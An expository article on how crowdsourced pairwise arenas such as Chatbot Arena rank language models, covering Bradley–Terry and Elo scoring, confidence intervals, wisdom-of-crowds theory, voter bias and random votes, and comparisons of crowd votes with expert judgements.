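# Crowdsourced Pairwise Arenas for Evaluating Language Models: The Wisdom-of-Crowds Argument, Costs and Reproducibility

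## How an arena turns votes into a ranking

A crowdsourced arena is a public website that ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using votes from its visitors. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into one score per model and sorts the models by score. The best-known arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena, though much of the research on it uses the original name. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

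The case for arenas is the old wisdom-of-crowds argument that some people may vote carelessly or for odd reasons, but errors in different directions should cancel out when thousands vote. Critics reply that many of the errors may point the same way, and that even if they don't, an arena is slow, expensive, hard to reproduce and of little use to a developer who wants an answer the same day. Much of this dispute depends on details of how arenas work, such as what a ten-point gap means or what it would take to get the same ranking twice.

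### Why not a fixed test

Language models are usually evaluated on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that anyone can run on a model at any time. A typical one is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the platform's methods, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that such tests are popular partly because they are cheap and reproducible. They object that the tests miss the open-ended requests people make of chatbots, such as writing a cover letter or helping with a program that will not run. Many of these requests have no single correct answer to check against.

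The other problem is contamination. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data for later models, which may then recall the answers instead of working them out. An arena avoids this by having visitors continually supply new questions. Arena says that around 70% of prompts each month are fresh. Developers cannot know next month's prompts, but they can study the kinds of prompts visitors write and the kinds of answers visitors like, so Arena goes a little far in concluding that no model can prepare for them.

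LMSYS, the research collective that built Chatbot Arena, had evaluated its own chatbot, Vicuna, by asking GPT-4 to judge the answers. Its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (3 May 2023), listed three requirements for the system it wanted instead. The system had to handle many models, even when LMSYS could not collect enough data on every pair. It had to place a new model after relatively few trials. It also had to determine which of any two models ranked higher, or whether they tied.

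### One battle

A battle consists of a visitor's prompt, two models' answers and the visitor's vote. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts; the platform offers no preset questions because its designers wanted variety. It draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side without naming the models. A visitor who cannot decide may continue chatting with the same pair, but conversations averaged only 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, which ran to January 2024.

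The visitor then chooses one of four buttons. Two pick a winner, which counts as a decisive vote, and the other two read "tie" and "both are bad". In the current version, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws a new pair for the next prompt (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). Some of the models are unreleased and appear under code names.

Anonymity matters because a visitor who knows that one answer comes from a famous company may vote for the company. Chatbot Arena therefore ignores votes cast after the models' names are revealed. Votes in the mode where visitors choose the two models themselves don't count towards the ranking either, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Models can also reveal their identity by mentioning who made them, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords such as "GPT" and "Anthropic" to filter out conversations that revealed an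 identity.

Chiang and colleagues ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because, they argue, a large crowd of strangers cannot share a grading standard. One visitor might give a six to an answer that another would give an eight, so a model that happened to draw harsh graders would score lower. In a battle, the same person judges both answers to the same prompt, so that person's general severity does not favor either model. However, a decisive vote does not record how much better the winning answer was or whether it was any good. The "both are bad" button recovers a little of this information, but the resulting scores do not measure quality on an absolute scale.

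### From wins to scores

The obvious summary of a pile of battles is each model's win rate, but models do not all face the same opponents. One that mostly meets weak competitors will look strong. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool for paired comparisons since 1952, deals with this by giving every competitor a single strength $\xi$ and predicting each result from the difference between two strengths:

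$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

If the formula holds, the odds that A beats B are $e^{\xi_A - \xi_B}$, so adding differences in strength multiplies the odds. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C have never met. Both odds are 3 to 2, or 1.5. Under the formula, the odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. This inference lets an arena rank hundreds of models. With 427 models, there are 90,951 possible pairs, so nine million votes would come to only about a hundred per pair even if the platform spread them evenly.

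Leaderboards do not print $\xi$ itself. They print an arena score, which is the same strength on the scale familiar from chess, where a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds of winning:

$$\text{gap in points} = 400 \times \log_{10}(\text{odds})$$

Odds of 3 to 2 correspond to a gap of 400 × 0.176, or about 70 points, so A is rated 70 points above B and 141 above C. *Chatbot Arena compares chatbots side by side* (2023) reports that a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time and a 200-point lead means winning 76%. Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them.

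Converting point gaps into predicted win rates helps readers avoid reading too much into a leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up, which gives it a predicted win rate of 51% between the two. In a listing from earlier that month, the first and hundredth models were 87 points apart, so the hundredth would be expected to win about 38% of battles against the first.

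The platform finds the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the votes actually cast most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. With the three models above, the fit is perfect because two gaps can always match two results. But suppose A and C also meet and split 100 battles evenly. No set of strengths can produce 60%, 60% and 50% together. The best fit has A beating B 53% of the time and C 57% of the time, while the actual votes were 60% and 50%. Real models could easily behave like this, for instance if C is weak in general but good at the tasks A does badly.

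Chiang and colleagues know that the formula is an idealisation, so they take two precautions. They compute margins of error with the "sandwich" estimator, which stays valid in large samples even if the formula is false. They also weight each battle by the inverse of the chance that the platform would show that pair, because otherwise the scores would be skewed towards the pairs shown most often. Even with these steps, a single score does not describe every pairing correctly, but it is a well-defined average over all pairings with a valid margin of error.

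### Why the platform dropped Elo

For its first months Chatbot Arena used Elo ratings, the system of the chess world. Elo uses the same win-probability curve but updates the ratings after every game:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is A's result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), $E_A$ is the result that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints code from the platform's notebook that sets $K = 4$. A model with a predicted 60% chance of winning therefore gains 1.6 points if it wins and drops 2.4 if it loses.

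An update rule like this makes recent games count for more than old ones. That suits chess, where players can improve and a federation has to adjust ratings as tournament results arrive. A language model with fixed weights does not improve, however, and the platform has every past battle on file. LMSYS's December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, gives these two differences as the reasons for switching to a Bradley–Terry fit over the whole history, in which the order of the games makes no difference. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds the mathematical point that an Elo-style score keeps moving with the latest results indefinitely, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit converges on the true strengths as votes accumulate, provided that true strengths exist.

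LMSYS had already worked around the instability by shuffling the games into 1,000 different orders and combining the resulting ratings. This made the ratings stable, but the margins of error computed from the same shuffles were too wide. The switch hardly changed the average scores or the order of the models, but it gave more accurate margins of error.

The new method assumes that a model stays the same, but companies can alter a model behind its public name without notice. LMSYS therefore stopped pooling votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a surprisingly large difference. LMSYS could not tell whether visitors really preferred the March version. The visitors or their prompts might have changed over the summer, or the comparison might have been unfair because the March version had left the site before many rivals arrived.

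### Margins of error and tied ranks

A score from a finite number of votes is an estimate, so Chatbot Arena publishes a confidence interval with it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. If A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, its estimated lead is 70 points with an interval of roughly 0 to 140, which is barely enough evidence that A is better. If A wins 6,000 of 10,000, the estimate is the same but the interval shrinks to about 63 to 77. Halving an interval takes around four times as many votes, and the live leaderboard roughly fits this pattern. In mid-November 2026, Arena listed the top model at 1526 ± 10 after 4,273 votes and the second at 1522 ± 5 after 20,779.

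Chiang and colleagues propose a rule for ranking models by their intervals. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning that the bottom of the other model's interval lies above the top of its own. The third model in that November listing stood at 1511 ± 6, so its interval reached up to 1517. The intervals of the two models above it began at 1516 and 1517, so neither was clearly better, and under this rule all three tie for first place. The fourth model, at 1507 ± 6, reached only 1513. The top two models were clearly better than it but the third was not, so its rank is three.

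This rule errs in each model's favour. If the intervals are built to hold for all models at once, which makes them somewhat wider than intervals for a single model, then with high probability no model is ranked below its true position, though some may well be ranked above it. The reverse rule gives the worst rank that the data allow, and the current leaderboard shows the best and worst ranks as a "rank spread". In the November listing, two neighbouring models both had 1485 points, but the OpenAI model, with 43,925 votes, had a spread of 13th to 34th, while the Moonshot model, with 3,995 votes, had a spread of 9th to 50th.

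These intervals account only for chance variation in which votes were collected. They shrink as more votes come in, whether or not the voters are good at judging answers.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Some battles teach more than others. If one model has already beaten another 95 times in 100, one more battle between them is mostly a waste of a visitor's time. In its first week Chatbot Arena favoured pairings that LMSYS expected to be strong ones, then went over to drawing pairs uniformly to get better coverage. Chiang and colleagues replaced guesswork with a formula. It shows each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the margin of error on that pair's result:

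$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n+1}}$$

In this expression, $n$ is the number of battles between the two models in a pair, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the results. The difference falls quickly as $n$ grows, so if variances are equal, the arena selects a pair with 10 battles about thirty times as often as a pair with 100.

To measure the benefit, Chiang and colleagues fitted strengths to 213,576 real votes and then simulated new votes from those strengths, choosing the pairs either by the formula or at random. Estimating the win matrix, the table of every model's win rate against every other, to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the formula and 6,800 with random choice. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the formula and 17,200 with random choice.

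The paper calls the improvement substantial, and it is for the win matrix, which needs about a third fewer votes. But the leaderboard ranks models by score, and for scores the saving is under 5%. This is not very surprising, since the formula is based on the uncertainty of individual pairs, while the scores pool information across all pairs. A precision of 0.3 is also coarse. It equals about 52 points on the arena scale, more than the gap between first and twentieth place in November 2026. So clever sampling does rather little to reduce the number of votes a leaderboard needs. These results apply to the rule as designed and tested in simulation, not to how the platform allocated battles in practice.

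### From research project to company

The first leaderboard covered nine models and 4,700 votes, which visitors cast between 24 April and 1 May 2023. Vicuna led with 1169 points. By January 2024, around 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and the site was gathering one to two thousand votes a day. About 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoyed trying new models, and listed this as a limitation.

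In September 2024 the project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS presented the move in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) as a way to make the project more independent of the collective's other work. In April 2025 the project's leaders, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena. The site then had a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. In January 2026 the company shortened the name again, to Arena, and claimed more than five million monthly users.

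In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualized revenue from Arena's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars. The service's customers include the laboratories whose models Arena ranks. In October, Arena raised 200 million dollars at a valuation of 3.1 billion dollars (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

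### What "reproducible" can mean

People who disagree about whether arena rankings are reproducible often mean different things by the word. It has at least three meanings, and a ranking can be reproducible in one sense but not in another.

Recomputing a published ranking from the same votes can show only that it was calculated correctly. This was easy to do in 2023, because LMSYS released the votes behind its first leaderboard and a notebook that calculated the ranking. Today Arena shares only part of its voting data, so outsiders can test the method on the released votes but cannot rebuild the whole current leaderboard.

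Repetition means obtaining the same ranking from newly collected votes. This is the harder requirement, and static benchmarks have an advantage here because their questions stay fixed, whereas an arena's visitors and prompts change. LMSYS tried a small repetition after the puzzling GPT-4 result. It put the March version back on the site and collected 1,000 new votes, some of them from direct battles with the June version. The older model's performance held up. A test of one model with 1,000 votes is limited evidence, but it counts against the idea that a change in the crowd produced the whole gap.

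A ranking is robust if it holds up under small changes to the set of votes or models. Arena offers one rough check, a version of its text leaderboard that leaves out ties. In mid-November 2026, the top model had 3,309 votes in that version and 4,273 in the ordinary one, so almost a quarter of its votes were ties. Its score rose from 1526 to 1550 without them, because ties pull every win rate towards one half and bring the scores closer together. The top eight models kept their order, but an Anthropic model moved up from eleventh to ninth, where a single point had separated three models on the ordinary leaderboard.

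## Theory: which errors averaging removes and which it leaves

Whether a bigger crowd gives a better ranking depends on the kind of mistakes voters make. If most of them are wrong in the same direction, a narrow margin of error does not make the ranking accurate.

*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) criticises Chatbot Arena as expensive, slow and irreproducible, and proposes a cheaper test, but it also gives the usual argument for trusting the crowd. It says that the arena's judgements of varied and complex answers are stable because the noise in individual judgements averages out over a large number of samples, which reduces what the paper calls grading bias. However, the paper's definition of grading bias covers both bias and error in the grading, and averaging affects the two very differently.

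As evidence, they cite *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Combinatorial Problems* (Yi, Steyvers and colleagues, 2012), which reports an experiment with geometric puzzles. Earlier results in the same tradition include Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 and Galton's analysis of a 1906 weight-guessing contest. Each of these results holds only under certain conditions, and an arena meets only some of them.

### Guessing the weight of an ox

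At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and sorted the other 787 (*Vox Populi*, 1907). The middle guess was 1,207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of less than 1%. Single guesses were generally much less accurate, and about half of them were more than 37 lb from the middle one.

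Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked these figures against Galton's worksheets and found small copying errors. The median guess was 1,208 lb, the weight was 1,197 lb, and the mean of all the guesses was exactly 1,197 lb. The exact match was partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the mean of 787 of them would typically miss by about 2 lb even if the crowd had no bias.

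Galton thought it helped that the entry fee discouraged jokes, the prizes encouraged effort, and no orator had swayed the crowd. He also compared the average competitor with the average voter. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most of the competitors were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, and so experts. Arena visitors pay no fee and win no prize for voting carefully, but they write their own prompts, so many of them presumably know something about what they asked.

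Galton's cards also show what is lost when people vote instead of estimating. More than half of the guesses were 1,208 lb or higher. If the organisers had asked only whether the ox weighed more than 1,200 lb, and everyone had answered in line with their guess, the majority would have wrongly said yes, although the mean of the same guesses was exactly right. The mean was right because the low guesses tended to miss by more than the high ones. A yes-or-no vote doesn't record the size of those misses, just as a decisive vote in an arena doesn't record how much better the voter found the winning response.

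### Majority votes and juries

The classic result for votes is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, which a group settles by majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises. Every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above one half. The voters are also right or wrong independently of each other. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is then

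$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises with $n$ and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right if each voter is right less than half the time. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.

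How quickly majorities become reliable as the group grows depends heavily on how often each voter is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, majorities become more than 80% reliable at 17 voters when each is right 60% of the time, 71 at 55%, 1,771 at 51% and 7,083 at 50.5%.

These figures also apply to closely ranked models on a leaderboard. At a 51% win rate, like the one predicted between the top two models on 22 November 2026, the better model would need 1,771 direct battles to have an 80% chance of coming out ahead, even if the votes contain no bias. Battles against other models also affect the scores, so the two need not meet that often.

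### Combining solutions to a puzzle

Ni and colleagues cite an experiment by Yi and colleagues rather than Condorcet, whose result is of a different kind. Yi and colleagues used data from 101 people who had separately solved the same six puzzles. In three puzzles the task was to connect 30, 60 or 90 dots into a network with the least total length of line, and in the other three it was to find the shortest round trip through all the dots. These solutions can't simply be averaged, because two people may draw entirely different routes. Yi and colleagues instead counted how many people had joined each pair of dots, and then built the valid network or route that used the most popular links.

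The average person's round trips were 9.3% longer than the shortest possible ones, the best person's were 2.4% longer, and the combined ones were 0.2% longer. For the networks, the corresponding figures were 6.1%, 0.64% and 0.59%. The 0.2% somewhat overstates how well combining works, because it comes from the best of many settings that Yi and colleagues tried for their combining rule. With poor settings, the combined round trips could be up to 5.6% too long, which is still better than the average person's.

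The method works because many people find the same good links, while their bad links differ. It also works when no formula can score an answer. In another experiment, 30 volunteers tried to redraw a network from memory, and the combined drawings matched the originals about as well as the best volunteer's did. *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, by Steyvers, Lee and colleagues, is closer to the leaderboard case because it combines people's attempts to put things in order, such as historical events by date. In all these tasks, though, a correct answer existed before anyone was asked, and everyone worked on the same problem.

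### Where an arena differs

Each battle in an arena has one voter, and usually nobody else sees that prompt with those two answers. If the voter picks the worse answer, no other votes on that battle can correct the mistake.

The averaging happens later, in the model's score. Suppose A gives the better answer in 60 of 100 battles with B, and voters make ten mistakes. If five mistakes favour A and five favour B, A still wins 60 battles and its score is correct. If all ten favour B, each model wins 50. The errors must therefore cancel over the whole collection of battles, though they need not cancel on any particular prompt.

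Spreading an arena's votes over many prompts is mostly an advantage for ranking models. A thousand votes over a thousand prompts are much better evidence of how the models compare in general than a thousand votes on one prompt, which would settle which model answered that prompt better but reveal little about any other. The drawback is that the vote count alone cannot show how often voters err, because visitors who prefer different models may simply have asked different things. To measure the errors, researchers have to show the same battles to additional judges, as some have done with experts.

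### Bias that voters share

Let $\theta$ be the share of battles in which careful judges would prefer A to B, and let $\theta + b$ be the share in which ordinary visitors do. The difference $b$ is the shared bias. If an arena collects $n$ independent votes, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the observed win rate $\hat p$ has a mean squared error of

$$E\big[(\hat p - \theta)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

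More votes shrink the part that comes from chance, $\sigma^2/n$, as far as anyone likes. They leave $b^2$ exactly where it was.

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but the crowd's liking for A's style adds three percentage points to A's win rate. A single vote has a variance of about 0.25. After 100 votes the typical error, the square root of the formula above, is 5.8 percentage points, most of it from chance. After 10,000 votes it is 3.04 points, and after a million it is 3.00. Beyond about 280 votes, bias contributes more to the error than chance does. On the arena scale, a win rate of 53% is a lead of 21 points, three times the lead of the top model in November 2026. The margin of error does not include this bias, so after 10,000 votes the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 54% and exclude the true value of 50%.

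A shared bias affects the ranking only if it favours some models over others. If visitors reward a friendly tone but all models are equally friendly, the ranking does not change. Bias can also enter through the prompts. Ni and colleagues compared prompts from Chatbot Arena's website with questions from across the web and with conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and found that a higher proportion of the Arena prompts were technical. Even if visitors judged every answer perfectly, scores based on those prompts would lean towards models good at technical work.

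A defender of arenas can object that an arena measures visitors' preferences, so if visitors like A's style, they prefer A and $b$ is zero by definition. I think this objection fails only as a defence of the wisdom-of-crowds argument, which needs a right answer for the crowd to approach.

An arena score can fairly be described as a measure of what visitors like. Someone who reads the leaderboard that way can ignore much of the bias, but someone who reads it as a list of the most capable models cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about presidential elections. It is unclear whether the question is who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and the standard of correctness depends on which question is meant.

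### Votes that err together

The term $\sigma^2/n$ holds only for independent votes. If every pair of votes has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$, and $n$ votes carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 votes are worth about 99. Collecting a million hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 100.

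Even a correlation of 0.01 between votes can greatly increase the margin of error. Between two evenly matched models, this correlation arises if some influence common to all voters typically moves the win rate up or down by five percentage points. The influence could be a fashion for a certain layout or a news event that changes what people ask about. With 10,000 votes, the margin of error would then be about ten percentage points, but treating the votes as independent would give about one. For a single leaderboard at a single moment, such an influence has one fixed value and acts just like the bias $b$. It appears as correlation only when one considers the many crowds that might have voted.

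Correlation between votes is a serious threat when it comes from influences that reach the whole crowd, but it does far less damage if it stays within each visitor's own votes. Chatbot Arena's first 240,000 votes averaged about 2.7 per person. If everyone cast roughly the same number, and each person's votes had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the total would still carry as much information as about 130,000 independent votes.

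According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a secret ballot does not prevent voters from making the same errors. It stops one person's vote from affecting another's, but people who never interact may still share misleading evidence, habits of thought or distracting surroundings, which tend to make their errors coincide.

The entry gives a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for this. If jurors are right 70% of the time in ordinary cases but only 30% of the time when a convincing witness is lying, which happens in one case out of five, each juror is right 62% of the time overall. By Condorcet's original formula, a very large jury of this kind would almost never be wrong. But it actually gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. In an arena, a "case" might be the question of which of two models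 is better. A large crowd could order most pairs correctly and still consistently rank a model too high because its answers sound better than they are.

### What blind voting secures

Experiments on social influence show why it is worth keeping voters from seeing each other's votes. In 2011 Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers after seeing other people's. Bownds (2011), in *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"*, quotes the three effects they describe: the answers became less diverse without the group becoming more accurate, the range of answers narrowed so that the true value lay closer to its edge, and people grew more confident although their answers had not improved.

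*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* compares several kinds of social information. Crowds that saw the current consensus did worse than crowds that saw no social information, while showing people the most recent or most confident answers made little difference. The consensus condition resembles online rating sites, where visitors see the average rating before adding their own. Social influence is most dangerous when the crowd starts out biased. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people then move towards the common answers and the group converges on a wrong value, which looks like agreement.

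Social influence does not always make a group's estimates worse. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people made 15,562 estimates. Groups did better with equal influence among members when their initial, independent guesses were roughly normally distributed, but unequal influence worked better when a few guesses were wildly high, because a plain average gives extreme guesses too much weight. This exception probably matters little to arenas, since a vote for A or B cannot be an extreme value. All of these experiments asked for facts or numbers with a true value, so they bear on chatbot votes only indirectly.

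Chatbot Arena avoids the most obvious kind of herding because each visitor judges a new pair of answers and has no earlier verdicts on that pair to copy. It also hides the models' names so that their reputations don't influence the vote. But blind voting doesn't remove common causes of error. Visitors who have never met may all favour the same layout or miss the same kind of factual error. Anonymity is also imperfect, since Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, could often identify a model by comparing an answer with the output of candidate models.

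### Random votes

Some visitors may click without reading. Suppose a share $e$ of decisive votes is random, like coin tosses, and the rest would give A a win rate of $p$. The arena then observes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + \frac{e}{2}$$

Random votes pull every win rate towards one half, and collecting more of them does not correct this. If A should win 60 of 100 battles and a tenth of all verdicts are reversed, A loses six wins and gains only four, which leaves it with 58. Galton's competitors could guess too high or too low, so their errors could cancel, but these reversals do not fully cancel because the stronger model has more wins than losses to reverse.

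The effect on arena scores, with a fifth of the votes random, is as follows.

| Win rate without random votes | Gap in points | Win rate with 20% random votes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 58% | 56 |
| 75% | 191 | 70% | 147 |
| 90% | 382 | 82% | 263 |

Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. Even a model that should win every battle would appear to win only 90% of them.

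Smaller gaps also take more votes to detect. If a share $e$ of the votes is random, a close contest needs about $1/(1-e)^2$ times as many votes, which is 1.6 times as many when a fifth are random and 4 times as many when half are. With no random votes, it takes about 9,600 direct battles to bring the margin of error on a 51% win rate down to one percentage point, the size of the lead over an even split. With a fifth of the votes random, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points, and it takes about 15,000 battles to bring the margin of error down to that size. With half random, the lead is 0.5 points and it takes about 38,400 battles.

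If the share of random votes is the same for every pair, the order of the models survives, because the formula preserves the order of the win rates. This is the strongest part of the wisdom-of-crowds argument, since even a rather careless crowd can produce the right order, given enough votes. The guarantee fails if that share varies between pairs. For example, if visitors tend to click at random when the answers are long, a strong model that writes long answers loses more of its lead than its rivals do and may fall behind one of them.

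### When voters want different things

The argument so far assumes that there is a true order for the votes to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that judgements of taste may have no correct answer, and much of what people ask chatbots for is partly a matter of taste. Averaging such votes still produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the rule used to combine them.

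Suppose 60% of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody votes carelessly or makes a mistake.

| Battle | The 60% group prefers | The 40% group prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A wins 60% |
| A against C | A | C | A wins 60% |
| B against C | B | B | B wins 100% |

A beats both of its rivals by a clear majority, winning 60% of its battles against B and 60% against C. B wins all of its battles against C, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A and 20% for C. If all three pairs meet equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, 53 points above A and 269 above C. It predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but B actually wins only 40% of those battles. More votes would only make the estimate of the 53-point lead more precise. If C, which nobody ranks first, is removed, only the battles between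 A and B remain, and A leads by 70 points.

When all pairs meet equally often, the fit ranks models by their average win rate. This is because maximum likelihood chooses the strengths so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For example, over 100 battles against each rival, B wins 40 against A and 100 against C, while the fit predicts about 58 and 82. Both total 140. A model with a higher fitted strength has more predicted wins than a weaker one, because it has a better chance against every third model and is favored when the two meet. Since predicted and actual totals match, it must also have more actual wins.

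This is equivalent to an old voting rule, the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. Ten voters split as in the example give A 22 points, B 24 and C 14. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the equivalence for preferences that depend on "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a choice but does not appear in the data, such as the voter's identity. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

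*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the theorem and warns that it may fail when some pairs meet more often than others. In the example, A would top an unweighted fit if B and C met less than a third as often as the other two pairs, because B would get less credit for its easy wins over C. The weights in the fit LMSYS designed correct for uneven sampling, but the ranking still depends on which models are in the arena. Fleisig and colleagues point out that developers could exploit this dependence.

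B can still be a reasonable winner, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of voters rank A last. A company choosing one chatbot for all its staff might well prefer B. Someone choosing only between A and B has more reason to look at their direct battles.

Neither method accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out helps them slightly but seriously harms the poorer students who depend on the information. A count of preferences would favour leaving it out, even though the harm to the poorer students could outweigh the benefit to the others.

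The two groups in the A, B and C example could also be types of prompt. If 60% of prompts ask for writing, where A is best, and 40% ask for code, where A is worst, the arithmetic is the same even if all visitors have identical tastes. Separate rankings would then remove the conflict, with A first for writing and B first for code.

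## Comparisons of crowd votes with expert judgement

For its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena's methods, LMSYS had experts rejudge a sample of battles. Voters recognised the stronger of two very unequal models, but on individual battles they agreed with the experts only slightly more often than expected by chance. LMSYS concluded that the crowd agreed well with the experts, but these results support only a weaker claim.

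### The 160-battle study

LMSYS picked 160 battles at random from two pairings, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13b and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three models are long obsolete, and GPT-4-Turbo was easily the strongest. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, judged the answers blind, checked facts with tools such as a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| Judges compared | Agreement, Llama-2-13b battles | By chance | Agreement, GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | By chance |
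|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| First and second expert | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The paper calls the crowd's agreement with the experts high and notes that the experts also disagreed with each other. But GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever was judging, so two judges would often agree by chance. Someone who voted for it every time would have matched the first expert in about 89% of the Llama-2-13b battles, far more often than the crowd did. The chance columns, calculated from each judge's win rates, show how often two judges would agree if each chose GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did, but in battles picked at random. These figures are approximate because they treat every verdict as a win or a loss. By this estimate, the crowd and the first expert agreed no more often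 than chance in one of the pairings.

The choice of models also limits what the study can show about a modern leaderboard. Based on the crowd's votes, GPT-4-Turbo was about 254 points ahead of Llama-2-13b and 203 ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo, but in November 2026 only 87 points separated the first model from the hundredth. A crowd that can tell a very good model from a mediocre one may still be unable to rank two good ones.

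### How many random votes would explain the gap

In both pairings the experts gave GPT-4-Turbo more wins than the crowd did. Random votes would have this effect, because they pull win rates towards one half. If $p$ is the expert's win rate and $p'$ the crowd's, the share of random votes needed to explain the difference is

$$e = \frac{p - p'}{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

| Opponent | Crowd's win rate for GPT-4-Turbo | Expert's win rate | Random votes needed |
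|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% | 89.4% (first expert) | 21% |
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% | 86.9% (second expert) | 15% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% (first expert) | 19% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 89.4% (second expert) | 33% |

Random clicking alone does not explain the agreement rates, however. If 21% of the votes in the battles with Llama-2-13b had been random and the rest had matched the first expert, visitors and expert would have agreed in about 90% of battles. They agreed in 73%, so they must have differed in both directions. Leaving ties aside, visitors chose Llama-2-13b against the expert's judgement in roughly 18% of battles and GPT-4-Turbo against it in roughly 9%. About 70% of the disagreement therefore cancelled out, much as expected from the wisdom-of-crowds argument, and the rest produced the eight-point gap in win rate.

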